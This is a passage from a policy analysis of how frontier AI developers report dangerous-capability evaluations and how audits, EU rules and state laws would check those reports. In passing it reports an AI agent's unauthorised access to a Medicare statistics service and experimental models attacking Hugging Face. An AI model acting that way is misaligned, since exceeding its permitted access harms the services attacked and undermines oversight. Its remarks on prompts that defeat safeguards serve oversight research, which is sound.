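Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. Two of the three graders usually scored each test separately, although only one did the first pass on Gemini. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent the grades to the companies for comment. The graders had all helped to write STREAM, and the companies had written their reports before it existed. The grades therefore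 measure how far good voluntary reports fell short of one group's idea of a complete report, not whether the companies broke any rules.

| Report and test | Applicable criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|
| o3, questions on laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 11 of 20 |
| o3, long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, highest count for any test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, highest count for any test | 5 of 19 |

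Reed and colleagues also identified the best performance on each criterion across the three reports. They counted 23 criteria instead of 28, apparently because they merged those that are alternatives to each other. For 16 of the 23, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully, and for eight of those, at least one met it fully. A developer that copied its rivals' best reporting practices would have improved its own report a great deal. For example, all three companies used versions of the same virology test, but only Google gave a margin of error, and only the other two gave a human score.

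Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and readers could see that it did somewhat better than they had. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. That is a much more worrying picture, and all the information was already public. (The comparison is too kind to the model on the virology test, where the humans had taken a harder version.)

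No report met any of the remaining seven criteria, even partly. Reed and colleagues discuss three of these, noting that no report included sample questions, a detailed account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what results would have falsified the developer's conclusion.

Anthropic's report on Claude 4 shows why the sample questions matter. It included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether the questions called for recalling facts or planning an attack. Reed and colleagues accept that developers might fear helping attackers or having future models train on the published questions, but they think one partly redacted example carries little risk. They suspect that developers withheld elicitation details because these could help attackers or be commercially valuable, and they recommend attestation for those details.

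Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the missing falsification conditions. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The AI Lab Watch post complains that o3 had equalled or beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, yet the company did not explain why the model fell short of the threshold or what score would have put it over. The author thinks explaining this "should be easy". Reed and colleagues are more sympathetic, because companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of applying a formula. They suggest that developers publish an indicative set of worrying results beforehand and remain free to change their minds if they explain why. That seems a fair compromise, because a developer hasn't really tested anything if it can't describe a result that would have worried it.

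### Two versions of a virology test

All three companies used a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, about problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks the single right answer from a list. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better at practical virology than o1.

SecureBio later tested both models on the version it recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer. On this harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling and could no longer show improvement. The difference between no progress and a gain of nine percentage points in one generation matters to a regulator trying to judge how fast the danger is growing.

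This case supports prescription less clearly than it first appears to. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI stated which format it used, so a rule requiring developers to disclose the answer format would have changed nothing. Readers also needed to know how the format affected the score. STREAM requires developers to flag scoring details that could meaningfully affect the results, and OpenAI did explain its changes to ProtocolQA, which it had made harder by turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. To ensure that numbers were comparable, a regulator would have to prescribe the version of the test as well, and then deal with tests going out of date.

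### Has reporting improved since?

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and they recommended grading later ones too. Nobody seems to have published similar grades for the 2026 reports. Anthropic's account of the RNA puzzle for Mythos 5.1 would probably score well on several criteria, since it gives the number of attempts, the limits on the model's time and computing, and the size and background of the human group. It would score worse on varying the conditions.

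Broader evidence comes from AI benchmarks in general, most of which are unrelated to dangerous capabilities. By June 2026, Ghosh and colleagues had collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They grouped these by model, benchmark and measure, and found that 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one basic setting needed to run the test again, such as the maximum length of the model's answer. In 180 cases, both a developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries included none.

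These figures come from one database, compiled partly by automatic collection from leaderboards, and some developers may have reported the settings in documents that the database doesn't include. Still, someone comparing models through such public sources would have lacked the same information.

### Results with and without safeguards

STREAM requires developers to say which safeguards were active during a test. Bowen and colleagues, who all work at the research organisation FAR.AI, want every developer to report both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. The pre-mitigation results estimate what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards, whether by tricking the model with clever prompts, retraining it or stealing it. The post-mitigation results show how well the safeguards resist someone who has only ordinary access. Neither can stand in for the other, as a comparison of the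 four possible outcomes shows:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability | Refuses | Probably safe to release, even for anyone to download |
| No dangerous capability | Complies | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous capability | Refuses | May be safe behind a controlled service, if the developer guards against theft and retraining |
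| Dangerous capability | Complies | Not safe to release until the safeguards are stronger |

A survey of company reports in early 2025 found that few gave both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. Google published only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5, even though customers could retrain two versions of the model on any data and so easily remove the safeguards. For Claude 3 and 3.5, Anthropic published results only for a "low-refusal" version, not the safeguarded one, and didn't say how often the low-refusal version refused. OpenAI's report on o1 included both kinds of results.

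Bowen and colleagues then tried the idea on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 chemistry questions bland enough that the models almost always answered. To measure refusals, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions to sound like dangerous requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 knew the most, with 70% to 75% of their answers correct, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous-sounding requests, while the other three complied with only 10% to 15%.

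If the danger threshold is 60%, o1 belongs in the third row of the table and GPT-4o in the fourth, a difference that nobody could see from the knowledge scores alone. If the threshold is 80%, none of the models counts as dangerous. The sample of 39 requests is small and chemistry questions are a crude proxy for making weapons, so the exercise illustrates the method but is weak evidence of how safe these models were. A developer needs to state its threshold because the same scores can support opposite decisions.

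Bowen and colleagues argue that refusal rates matter even if a model can't help with a weapon, because they show whether the safeguards will be ready for the next model, which may be capable. This is their reply to a sceptic who says that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. It is a good reason to give the results to a regulator that plans ahead, but a weaker reason to hold up a release. They also concede that a version without safeguards is itself a security risk, since someone could steal it, and recommend restricting access to it.

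Pre-mitigation results don't always show the most a model can do. McCaslin and colleagues note that in two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without. Training a model never to refuse may damage its other abilities, so a developer that reports results only for the version without safeguards could understate the danger.

Bowen and colleagues would require that these results be given to approved government bodies. The public would get less detail, but would at least learn which capability thresholds the model had crossed.

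### What the European Union requires

The European Union has gone further than any American state in prescribing what reports contain. Its AI Act sets general duties, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns them into specific commitments. The chapter on safety and security applies only to what the European Commission calls "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". Developers don't have to sign the Code, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that developers who follow it comply with the Act, so those developers will have less paperwork.

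A developer that signs must give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, or an interim version if it has good reason for a short delay. The report has to cover:

- **The model:** its design, training, abilities and expected uses, the versions on offer, and the principles it is supposed to follow.
- **The reasons for going ahead:** why the developer considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it has left, which foreseeable conditions would undermine this reasoning, and how it made the decision.
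- **The risk analysis:** how the developer identified and estimated the risks, what it assumed about use, and how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk from a fully elicited model.
- **The evaluations:** the results, the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation, and comparisons with human scores where these apply.
- **Samples:** at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
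- **The evaluators' resources:** what access and support the developer gave its own testers and any outside ones.
- **The safeguards:** what the developer has done to prevent misuse and theft, and the limits of these measures.
- **The next six months:** how the developer plans to develop the model further, and how later versions may differ.
- **Outside reports:** any available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification for not having used one.
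- **Changes in the risk landscape:** anything about the model's development or use that has materially changed the risks.

The list covers all three gaps that Reed and colleagues discuss. Developers must describe their elicitation. They must hand over randomly chosen examples, whereas STREAM allows a developer to pick a flattering one. They must also say what new conditions would undermine their reasoning, while STREAM requires the test results that would have changed the verdict. The comparison with and without safeguards is close to what Bowen and colleagues want. They welcomed a similar passage in the second draft but worried that later drafts might drop it.

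The Code is less exact than STREAM about how much a developer must write. It lists "how you elicited the model" as a single item, whereas STREAM separates prompts, tools, sampling, retraining and resource limits, and distinguishes a minimal answer from a full one. A developer could therefore answer the Code's item informatively or vaguely. The AI Office can ask for more detail if the answer is vague, but readers of a public report can't. Researchers have studied company filings to see whether answers under prescribed headings like these become vaguer over time.

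### Complete reports of bad tests

The most serious objection to this approach is that a developer can answer every question and still have run a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues admit that a report can fully meet their standard even if its evaluations are "highly flawed". Ghosh and colleagues, whose system scores how completely each benchmark is documented, warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as proof of good testing.

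Their data show that such a score can mean little, because automatic documentation can raise it sharply without improving any of a benchmark's questions. For some of the benchmarks in their collection, another system, built on a language model, compiled documentation automatically from published sources. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, the documentation was 93% complete for those with an automatic record and 11% complete for the rest.

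But the purpose of a complete report is to let someone else judge the test. The regulator in the earlier example did nothing after a clean result from a test of unknown quality, but would have acted if a full account had shown that the test was weak. A complete account of a bad test is very useful to a reader who can recognise one. Ghosh and colleagues therefore show readers which fields are missing but refuse to give grades or a pass mark. McCaslin and colleagues do award points, and a company could easily quote its total in a press release.

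This reply assumes that the reader is competent, that the answers are true, and that the form covers the evidence that decided the case. The current version of STREAM might not cover that evidence. It covers only benchmarks, because red-teaming and human uplift studies need different questions. For Mythos 5.1, STREAM would have required a thorough account of the RNA puzzle but nothing comparable about the experts on whom Anthropic's CB-2 verdict mainly rested, such as how many there were, how Anthropic chose them, or how long they spent trying to plan attacks.

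## The case for independent checking of what developers report

A developer could answer every question in STREAM and still get the numbers wrong. Readers would have no way to notice, because all the evidence would come from the company that wants to release the model. That company hopes to find no dangerous capabilities, decides how hard to look for them, and then describes what it found. A better reporting form would improve only the description, so supporters of independent checking want the law to require a check by someone outside the company who can see its records and use its models.

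Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publication alone can't justify trust in the most capable models. Many of the details that matter are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret, and companies in other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework". Public information also rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad finding, and only someone with access to the company's own material can find out.

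Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test models and would gain if the law required developers to hire them. That is a reason to read the proposal carefully, but these contributors also know best what outsiders are currently allowed to see.

### Three kinds of check

People use the word "audit" for three different jobs. The hypothetical report on Heron 2 in the previous section, which gave an average score of 41% over ten runs of a virology test, shows how they differ.

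In a compliance check, the auditor reads the developer's frontier AI framework and checks whether staff followed it, for example whether they ran the virology test before the release and whether the review team got the results in time. The auditor needs to understand how the company works, but doesn't need to know much virology or use the model.

In a records check, the auditor uses the logs to recalculate the 41% and to look for runs that the report left out. If the developer ran the test fourteen times and dropped the four highest scores, the published average would be misleadingly low, and readers could not tell from the report alone.

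In a retest, an independent assessor gets access to the model and tries to elicit the capability, perhaps with better tools or more attempts than the developer used. The assessor might get 55% on the same test where the developer's honest result was 41%.

Checking a developer's records can't replace rerunning its tests. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic misreported its low RE-Bench score for Sonnet 3.6, so an auditor comparing the report with the logs would presumably have confirmed it. The score looked low only because METR also ran the test and got more than double the score.

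A records check removes doubt about whether a developer reported its result honestly, but it can't make up for a weak test. The regulator from the first section starts with a 20% estimate that a model is dangerous and acts if the estimate is above 10%. Suppose that one developer in ten would report a clean result whatever its test found. A clean report from a developer that claims to have used the strong test then lowers the estimate to 4.7%, rather than the 2.6% it would reach if every developer were honest. If a records check confirms the report, the estimate falls to 2.6%. An honest clean report from the weak test leaves the estimate at 11.6%, still above the threshold for action, whether or not an auditor reads the logs.

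If an assessor then runs the strong test on the same model and also finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 1.4%. This assumes that the two tests miss dangerous models for unrelated reasons. An assessor who borrows the developer's prompts and tools will probably miss whatever the developer missed, so a second negative result adds very little evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures instead of validating the ones the company picked.

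### How much an audit can rule out

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing broadly enough to include all three checks. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

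The audit would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a model can do harm without being released. An auditor who looked only at released products would have had no reason to examine the experimental models behind the attack on Hugging Face.

Since audits differ in depth, the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

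At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. A reader of their report can rule out mistakes that would show up in that material, but not the possibility that the company withheld information. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the starting point for frontier AI in general.

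At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust, and assess risks across the company. Readers can be more confident that the published result isn't an exception and that there is no obvious problem just outside the system tested. The paper sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.

At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors rely on still fewer assumptions, and only AAL-4 lets them rule out materially significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and the paper recommends that companies and funders pay for research and pilot projects to make them feasible.

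No audit available today can rule out that a determined company has fooled its auditor. To deal with outright fraud, regulators still have to depend on whistleblowers, investigators and penalties for false statements. Audits at the two feasible levels are more useful against carelessness, selective reporting and wishful thinking, which are probably more common than fraud.

Readers need to know how thorough an audit was to interpret its findings, just as they need a test's detection rate to interpret a negative result. "Our auditors found no problems" could describe a week spent reading documents that the company selected or several months inside its offices. The paper proposes that each audit report state its scope, its level of assurance and the reasoning behind its conclusions.

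Even a correct audit finding can also become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models, the software around them and their safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They recommend occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

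### What the new rules would have outsiders do

Governments are starting to require or encourage outside checks, but they do not all mean the same thing by them.

| Rule | Compliance check | Records check | Retest | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Every year | Probably, through the ban on false statements | No | Law, with audits from January 2028 |
| Massachusetts Senate bill | Every year | Probably, in the review of each risk report | Possible, but not clearly required | Awaiting agreement with the House |
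| Australian proposal | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Apparently | Announced, with no date for a bill |
| White House Accord | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Voluntary |

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Most of the law follows California's, but it adds an audit that neither California nor New York requires, according to Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies. A large developer must hire an independent third party to do the audit every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first counts as large, whichever is later.

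Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", and describe and explain any material deviation. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed, list the people involved, and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.

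The Act doesn't explicitly require the auditor to check test scores, but the auditor must judge compliance with the whole section on frameworks and reports. That section requires the developer to publish summaries of its results and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It's hard to see how an auditor could certify compliance with that ban without comparing at least some published claims with the records behind them. A careful auditor would ask for the test logs, and the "reasonably necessary" standard ought to cover them.

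A less careful auditor could confirm only that a summary exists. The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, described the audits only as a way to ensure compliance, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The Act relies on "generally accepted" auditing standards without saying what they are, so how thoroughly auditors examine evaluation results will depend on the standards the profession develops before 2028. The Act does require developers to publish their summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", which suggests that legislators wanted somebody to check the claims.

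The Act does not require a retest. It gives the auditor a right to materials but doesn't mention access to a model. A developer that ran a weak test and summarised it honestly could get a clean audit every year.

The audit could still have settled the dispute over the risk tiers missing from three of OpenAI's releases. Under the Illinois law, a developer must comply with its own framework, so an auditor would have to decide whether the missing tiers were a material deviation and report them if so. The auditor could also look at the evidence behind any tier the company did assign, which the Midas Project could not do. But an annual audit might not have reported on any of those releases until the following year.

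Illinois officials will not automatically see the full audit report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and other protected material. The state therefore starts with roughly the same information as the public, although the auditor has seen much more. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

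In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill whose AI provisions include a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois and a separate independent evaluation of each large developer's models at least every 120 days. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Donnie Fowler likened the Illinois audit to an annual inspection of a car's brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

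*Senate No. 3224* (2026), the Massachusetts Senate's amendment, would first require each developer to publish its own risk report at least every 180 days, covering the models it sells and any much more capable ones it uses internally. The report would have to contain enough evidence for "a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion" about the risk. This standard is more demanding than California's, because a one-line claim of "no concern" would clearly fail it.

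The outside evaluator would then make its own assessment of each type of catastrophic risk and of the models' ability to automate AI research. It would also review the risk report, checking whether the information was complete, the method rigorous and the redactions justified. It would have to state any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. The evaluator would get the unredacted documents, the developer's most capable models and "reasonable responses" to its questions.

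Supporters of the amendment describe the independent assessments it requires as testing. Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill*, a summary on the state senator's website, promises "in-depth, independent safety testing every four months". But the amendment requires only an "assessment", which an evaluator could arguably produce by reading the developer's results and asking questions. The evaluator would have the right to use the models, so it could repeat the developer's tests, but the amendment sets no minimum amount of testing. It also doesn't expressly guarantee access to a version of the model without safeguards, so an evaluator might be able to produce only post-mitigation results.

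The evaluator, not the developer, would publish the public version of its report within 30 days of delivering it. The report could be redacted only on grounds the bill allows, so a developer could not hide an unwelcome finding in a high-level summary. Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development.

The bill may never become law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the House version has no AI provisions and that negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since July 30. They were still deadlocked on December 3. If both chambers don't pass an agreed version by January 5, 2027, the bill expires with the session.

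On November 10, 2026, the Australian government announced plans for a new AI regulator and duties for frontier developers, in response to an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics service in June. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists third-party model evaluation among the duties, along with risk assessments, incident reports and security controls. "Model evaluation" suggests that outsiders would test the models themselves, not only read the company's paperwork. But the government had set no date for introducing a bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), so important details are still open, such as who picks the evaluator and what it may publish.

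**The White House Accord.** Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. In December the companies agreed to deadlines, under which each is to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026.

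Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the other deadlines is also odd, because companies are supposed to hire an auditor a month before January 31, 2027, their deadline for putting in place minimum internal standards for their safety controls. An auditor could usefully spend that month commenting on the standards. But the published deadlines don't require it to look at any evaluation results, and a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

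### Outsiders already inside the companies

Some developers have begun to give outside assessors access voluntarily. In October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

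OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Such access could take outside scrutiny beyond AAL-1, because people who work inside a company can see more than the documents it chooses to send. However, the comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank can't send its examiners away, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI offered this access voluntarily. An assessor that has agreed to study one risk may also have nothing to say about another, and a reader who sees four respected names could easily assume that between them they checked everything.

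A narrow redaction may remove a dangerous detail from a report and leave its conclusion intact, but a redaction that removes the description of how testers elicited the model's capabilities would leave a regulator unable to tell a strong test from a weak one. A delay can make the report useless to an official who has to decide this month whether to demand stronger safeguards, though it does no harm to researchers who will read the report next year.

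An outsider can also help without running any tests. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 questioned Anthropic's reliance on so few experts for its verdict. A compliance check or a records check might have missed this point, since Anthropic may have followed its policy and reported every number correctly. The Massachusetts bill would require this kind of criticism by making evaluators judge the rigour of the developer's method.

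### Are there enough assessors, and who should pay them?

Few organisations can test a frontier model well, and one sign of this is that Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements both involve METR. If the Massachusetts bill covered six developers, they would need at least 18 evaluations a year in total, plus six compliance audits.

Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing must grow quickly but worry that quick growth could turn it into a "checkbox exercise". They propose an accreditation programme with endorsements for specialities, and teams from several organisations when no single one has all the expertise. They also want legal protection for researchers and auditors who test models in good faith. The Massachusetts bill would let developers divide an evaluation among several assessors, as long as each states clearly which part it did. It would also have the Attorney General set standards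 for evaluators and help fund new ones.

The shortage of people who can retest models is a better argument against requiring retests immediately than against compliance and records checks. Comparing a report with test logs takes some technical skill, but far less than finding an ability that the model's own developer missed. A legislature could reasonably start with compliance and records checks for every large developer, and require retests only for the most capable models until more people can do them.

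Payment is the harder problem. Illinois bars developers and auditors from holding a financial interest in each other, and developers from making the fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another one next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to favor the findings the client would prefer. Researchers have run experiments on how auditors are paid and assigned, in industries where somebody could check the auditors' numbers afterwards.

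Massachusetts would require evaluators to be financially independent of the developer and to disclose their funding and other recent work for the company, in writing, to both the developer and the Attorney General. The Attorney General would also provide or arrange other funding, subject to the state's budget. Until that funding was available, the developer could pay evaluators at market rates. A small nonprofit that got most of its income from one AI company would presumably fail the independence test, which is sensible but makes the shortage worse.

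Brundage and colleagues would add standard contracts, so that a company can't choose an auditor for its easy terms, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. They also suggest an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors of listed companies in the United States. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This seems to be the most important of their safeguards, because it gives auditors a reason not to be lenient. Without it, only the developer could punish an auditor, and it would do so for being strict. Government testers avoid the problem of fees, but they have other limits.

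### Secrets, delay and legal risk

Every outsider with access to a model or its test logs is another person who could leak them. The danger is greatest for the material most needed for a good retest, such as a version of the model without safeguards or the prompts that produced dangerous answers.

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. They recommend showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements, or having an AI system summarise material that no outsider should see directly. The Illinois law and the Massachusetts bill both let developers impose such precautions. But an auditor who can't take notes or copy a log will struggle to recalculate a score or defend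 a finding that the company disputes. The Massachusetts bill would allow only "reasonable" security protocols, and Illinois should probably have added the same word.

OpenAI's main complaint about the Massachusetts bill, according to Ryan, is that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators fear. Anthropic supports the bill and has called it the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. Under the amendment, a developer would have to engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report, but could release models without waiting for the evaluation. The reviews might still cause some delay by taking up staff time. A weakness of this schedule is that a new model could be on sale for months before an outsider reported on it.

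Mandatory audits also create a legal risk for developers. Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" because they expose gaps between a company's policies and its practice, and that the findings could become evidence in lawsuits. This is mostly a benefit for regulators, but it gives companies a reason to be careful about what they write down, and Cooley advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential. An auditor can compare a report only with records that exist, so the best protection is to combine audits with a prescribed list of contents. A developer that kept no record of how many runs it made, or what tools the model had, would then have to leave a required answer blank.

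## The case for confidential reports to a government body

Under the Illinois law, a private auditor will see more than the state does. Supporters of confidential reporting think the government should see at least as much as the auditor. They want developers to send the government the details that are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and government experts to be able to ask questions and test the models themselves.

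The details most useful to a regulator are often the ones that would help an attacker. A complete threat model might name a pathogen, the step at which most amateurs fail and the point at which the AI model helps with it. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards works for anybody who copies it until the developer fixes the flaw. Developers also publish little about models they haven't released, although the models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were experimental.

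A government can combine a report with information that developers don't have. For example, an intelligence agency might know that a particular group already has a laboratory and lacks only expertise. A model's mediocre score on a troubleshooting test would then be more alarming than it looks.

The ability to run a test matters even more. If the regulator in the earlier example learns from a confidential report that a clean result came from the weak test, it acts, though in most such cases the model is harmless. If it can run the strong test itself, it can leave the model alone after a second clean result, while a positive result raises its estimate of the danger to about 70% (again assuming that the two tests' errors are independent).

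### Who would receive what

The most detailed early plan comes from Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Kolt did the work while at Google DeepMind, and two of the other contributors worked there, so the plan partly reflects what a developer thought it could live with. It sorts information by who should receive it:

| What the developer reports | Government | Other developers and independent experts |
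|---|---|---|
| Development and use: current and upcoming training runs, computing power, data, planned applications | Yes | No |
| Risks and harms: safety test results, signs of dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Yes | Yes |
| Mitigations: safeguards, monitoring, security, and occasions when internal procedures failed | Yes | Yes |

Rival developers would receive information only if they contributed their own, which gives them a reason to join and prevents free-riding. The independent experts, drawn from universities and civil society, would read the reports on risks and mitigations and advise the government on what to ask for.

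Kolt and colleagues admit that the line between the categories is blurry. In their biosecurity example, only the government would get a list of all the biology data used in training. But rivals and experts would see the details of scaffolding and fine-tuning in the developer's biological risk tests, which developers have been reluctant to publish.

Kolt and colleagues list four things a government recipient needs: the security to protect what it receives, the technical skill to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. They don't claim that any agency already has all four. They also suggest splitting up the reports so that, for example, a cybersecurity agency might receive the results on hacking and a biosecurity agency those on pathogens.

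Developers have reason to hold back, since a frank report could become evidence in a lawsuit, embarrass the company or help a competitor. Kolt and colleagues propose legal "safe harbors", modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation, that would protect companies from liability arising from their participation. They also propose penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. To protect reputations, the government could remove a developer's name before passing a report to rivals and experts, though readers might still identify the developer from the tests. In a voluntary version of the scheme, companies could pay a bond when they join and get it back gradually as they report in good faith.

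The plan doesn't specify how wide the safe harbour should be. A narrow one would only stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence, which would encourage candour with fairly little harm to the public. But a wider safe harbour could protect a company from being sued over a danger merely because it had reported that danger, which is too much protection to give in return for a report.

### Three tiers for biology

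The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* applies the same idea to individual items in a biological test report. The Forum is an industry body, and the tiers reflect its member companies' preliminary thinking.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, main results, limitations |
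| 2 | Trusted agencies, researchers, other developers and key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, ways of enhancing the model |
| 3 | Those who need it to fix or guard against the problem | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

Tier 1 includes human scores, overall risk levels before and after mitigation, and a sample question with the hazardous part blacked out. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded in 2025 contained a sample question, so the Forum recommended more openness than leading companies had practised.

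Many of the experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, meaning how they had enhanced a model for testing, but the group reached no consensus, so the item went into Tier 2. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the hours spent on elicitation or general principles, such as whether the model had tools. Public readers could then at least tell a two-day effort from a two-month one.

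The tier for some items can depend on the result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, its developer might publish little more than the overall risk level. Some of the experts want developers to publish more detail when they claim that a model lacks an ability, so that outsiders can check whether they looked hard enough. This seems right, because a weak test can miss an ability the model has, whereas a positive result is alarming whoever reports it.

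The scheme's weakness is that the developer decides what is hazardous. Government agencies receive Tier 3 material only "when appropriate", and the Forum's rule allows wider sharing only with high confidence that it will do no harm. A secretive company could follow that rule and withhold the same information as a cautious one.

### What governments have tried

| Scheme | What the government gets | What it may do next | Status in early December 2026 |
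|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | Red-team results, training activities, who holds the model | Nothing that would stop a release | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risk from internal use | Sue over violations of the law | In force |
| US testing agreements | Models, often before release and without safeguards | Test them and give feedback | Voluntary |
| US access scheme of June 2026 | Models up to 30 days before trusted partners | Test hacking ability and help choose the partners | Voluntary, rules unpublished |
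| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports of dangerous capabilities within seven days | Investigate and respond to security threats | Bill in the House |
| FRONTIER Act | Reports of incidents and catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict a model in an emergency | Bill in the House |
| EU AI Act | Model reports and serious incident reports | Evaluate, restrict or fine | Enforceable since August 2026 |

### The 2023 order

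In October 2023, President Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry, to make developers report to the Commerce Department. Kolt and colleagues explain that the requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences.

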